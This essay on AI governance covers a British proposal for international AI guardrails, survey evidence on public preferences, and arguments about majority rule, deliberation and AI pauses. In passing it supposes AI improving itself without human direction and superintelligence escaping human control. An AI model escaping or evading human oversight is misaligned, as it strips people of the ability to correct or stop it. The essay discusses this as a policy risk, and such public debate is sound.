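On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), countries would agree on four guardrails:

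- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is about technical loss of control. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The guardrails don't include a pause, but a strict reading of the first would mean not building a more powerful system unless someone can show that people will be able to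 step in when it goes wrong. How much the compact requires will therefore depend heavily on who must prove that a system can or can't be controlled.

The proposal does less about people's own sense of lost control. Under the guardrails, developers, experts and governments would make the decisions, and the public would receive information and reassurance. Burnham answers that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. That may satisfy people who feel that companies have taken over decisions that belong to governments, but it offers little to those who feel that their government ignores them too. The British vignette experiment on failure by success also suggests that people will want to know whether officials could still manage without AI, and none of the guardrails provides for that.

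Burnham's plan fits British opinion well. In the conjoint experiment, British participants preferred safety, government authority and international rules, and their preference for safety was the strongest of the seven countries. The main difficulty is abroad, since China and the United States, which lead the world in AI, were the only two countries where participants did not prefer international rules. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

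The government also wants an international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A reasonable argument for this order is that British rules alone would not bind American or Chinese developers. But waiting for an agreement makes protection for British citizens depend on governments they can't vote out. A domestic law could meanwhile give them rights over the AI that British employers and public offices use, without other countries' agreement.

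### Majorities, losers and minorities

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust and obey AI rules that match public preferences, and that such rules are more likely to last. By that standard, the American approach, which relies on companies to regulate themselves and puts innovation first, does worst. They base this argument on earlier research, since their experiment didn't measure whether people would obey or accept any of the rules.

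Another of their results strengthens the case for listening to majorities. Among 1,632 people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, the effect of safety on choices was 8.5 points smaller than among 6,446 people with none of these, and the preference for government was 8.6 points greater. Most officials and executives who make decisions about AI belong to the first group, so leaving the matter to them could give safety less weight than the public wants. Ignorance about AI doesn't obviously explain the gap. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else, although three questions are a limited test of knowledge.

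Legitimacy depends mostly on whether the people who lose accept the decision. Supporters of a pause would accept it because they wanted it, but an AI engineer whose work became illegal would need another reason. A fair process can provide one, especially if opponents had a chance to make their case and can try to reverse the decision later. Pollsters measure how many people want a pause but rarely ask the rest whether they would accept one.

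Majority opinion on AI is also an imperfect guide to detailed policy. People agree that safety should come first, but they are almost evenly split on whether governments or companies should write the rules. Their support for a particular restriction can shift by several points after they read a few sentences. These are good reasons to inform people before asking them to decide, but not to ignore them, because elected politicians also vote on technologies they don't understand, and companies lobby those politicians.

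A majority vote counts each person equally, however much they have at stake, so it can override the people most affected by AI, whether they want more of it or less. A blind person who relies on AI to describe photographs, or a patient waiting for a drug that AI might help to find, could lose far more from a ban than most of its supporters would gain. Universal Credit claimants, by contrast, are more averse than other Britons to letting AI decide benefits, so a vote of the whole public could impose a system on them that they would reject.

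Deliberation can help by putting those people in the same room as everyone else, but it has its own legitimacy problems. Organisers choose the experts and write the questions. An assembly of a hundred people may also reach a thoughtful conclusion that millions of others, who never heard the arguments, see no reason to accept. Ireland dealt with this by following a citizens' assembly on abortion, held in 2016 and 2017, with a national referendum in 2018 on changing the constitution.

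The harder a restriction is to undo, the more deliberation it should require. With clear majority support, Congress could reasonably adopt a one-year pause, with exemptions for people who would suffer most, and use the year to hold assemblies on what should follow. A permanent ban that later majorities could not easily lift would bind people who had no part in the decision, including those too young to vote. Allowing superintelligence could be at least as hard to reverse. If it escaped human control, no later vote could restore that control, so allowing it needs informed public consent as much as banning it does.
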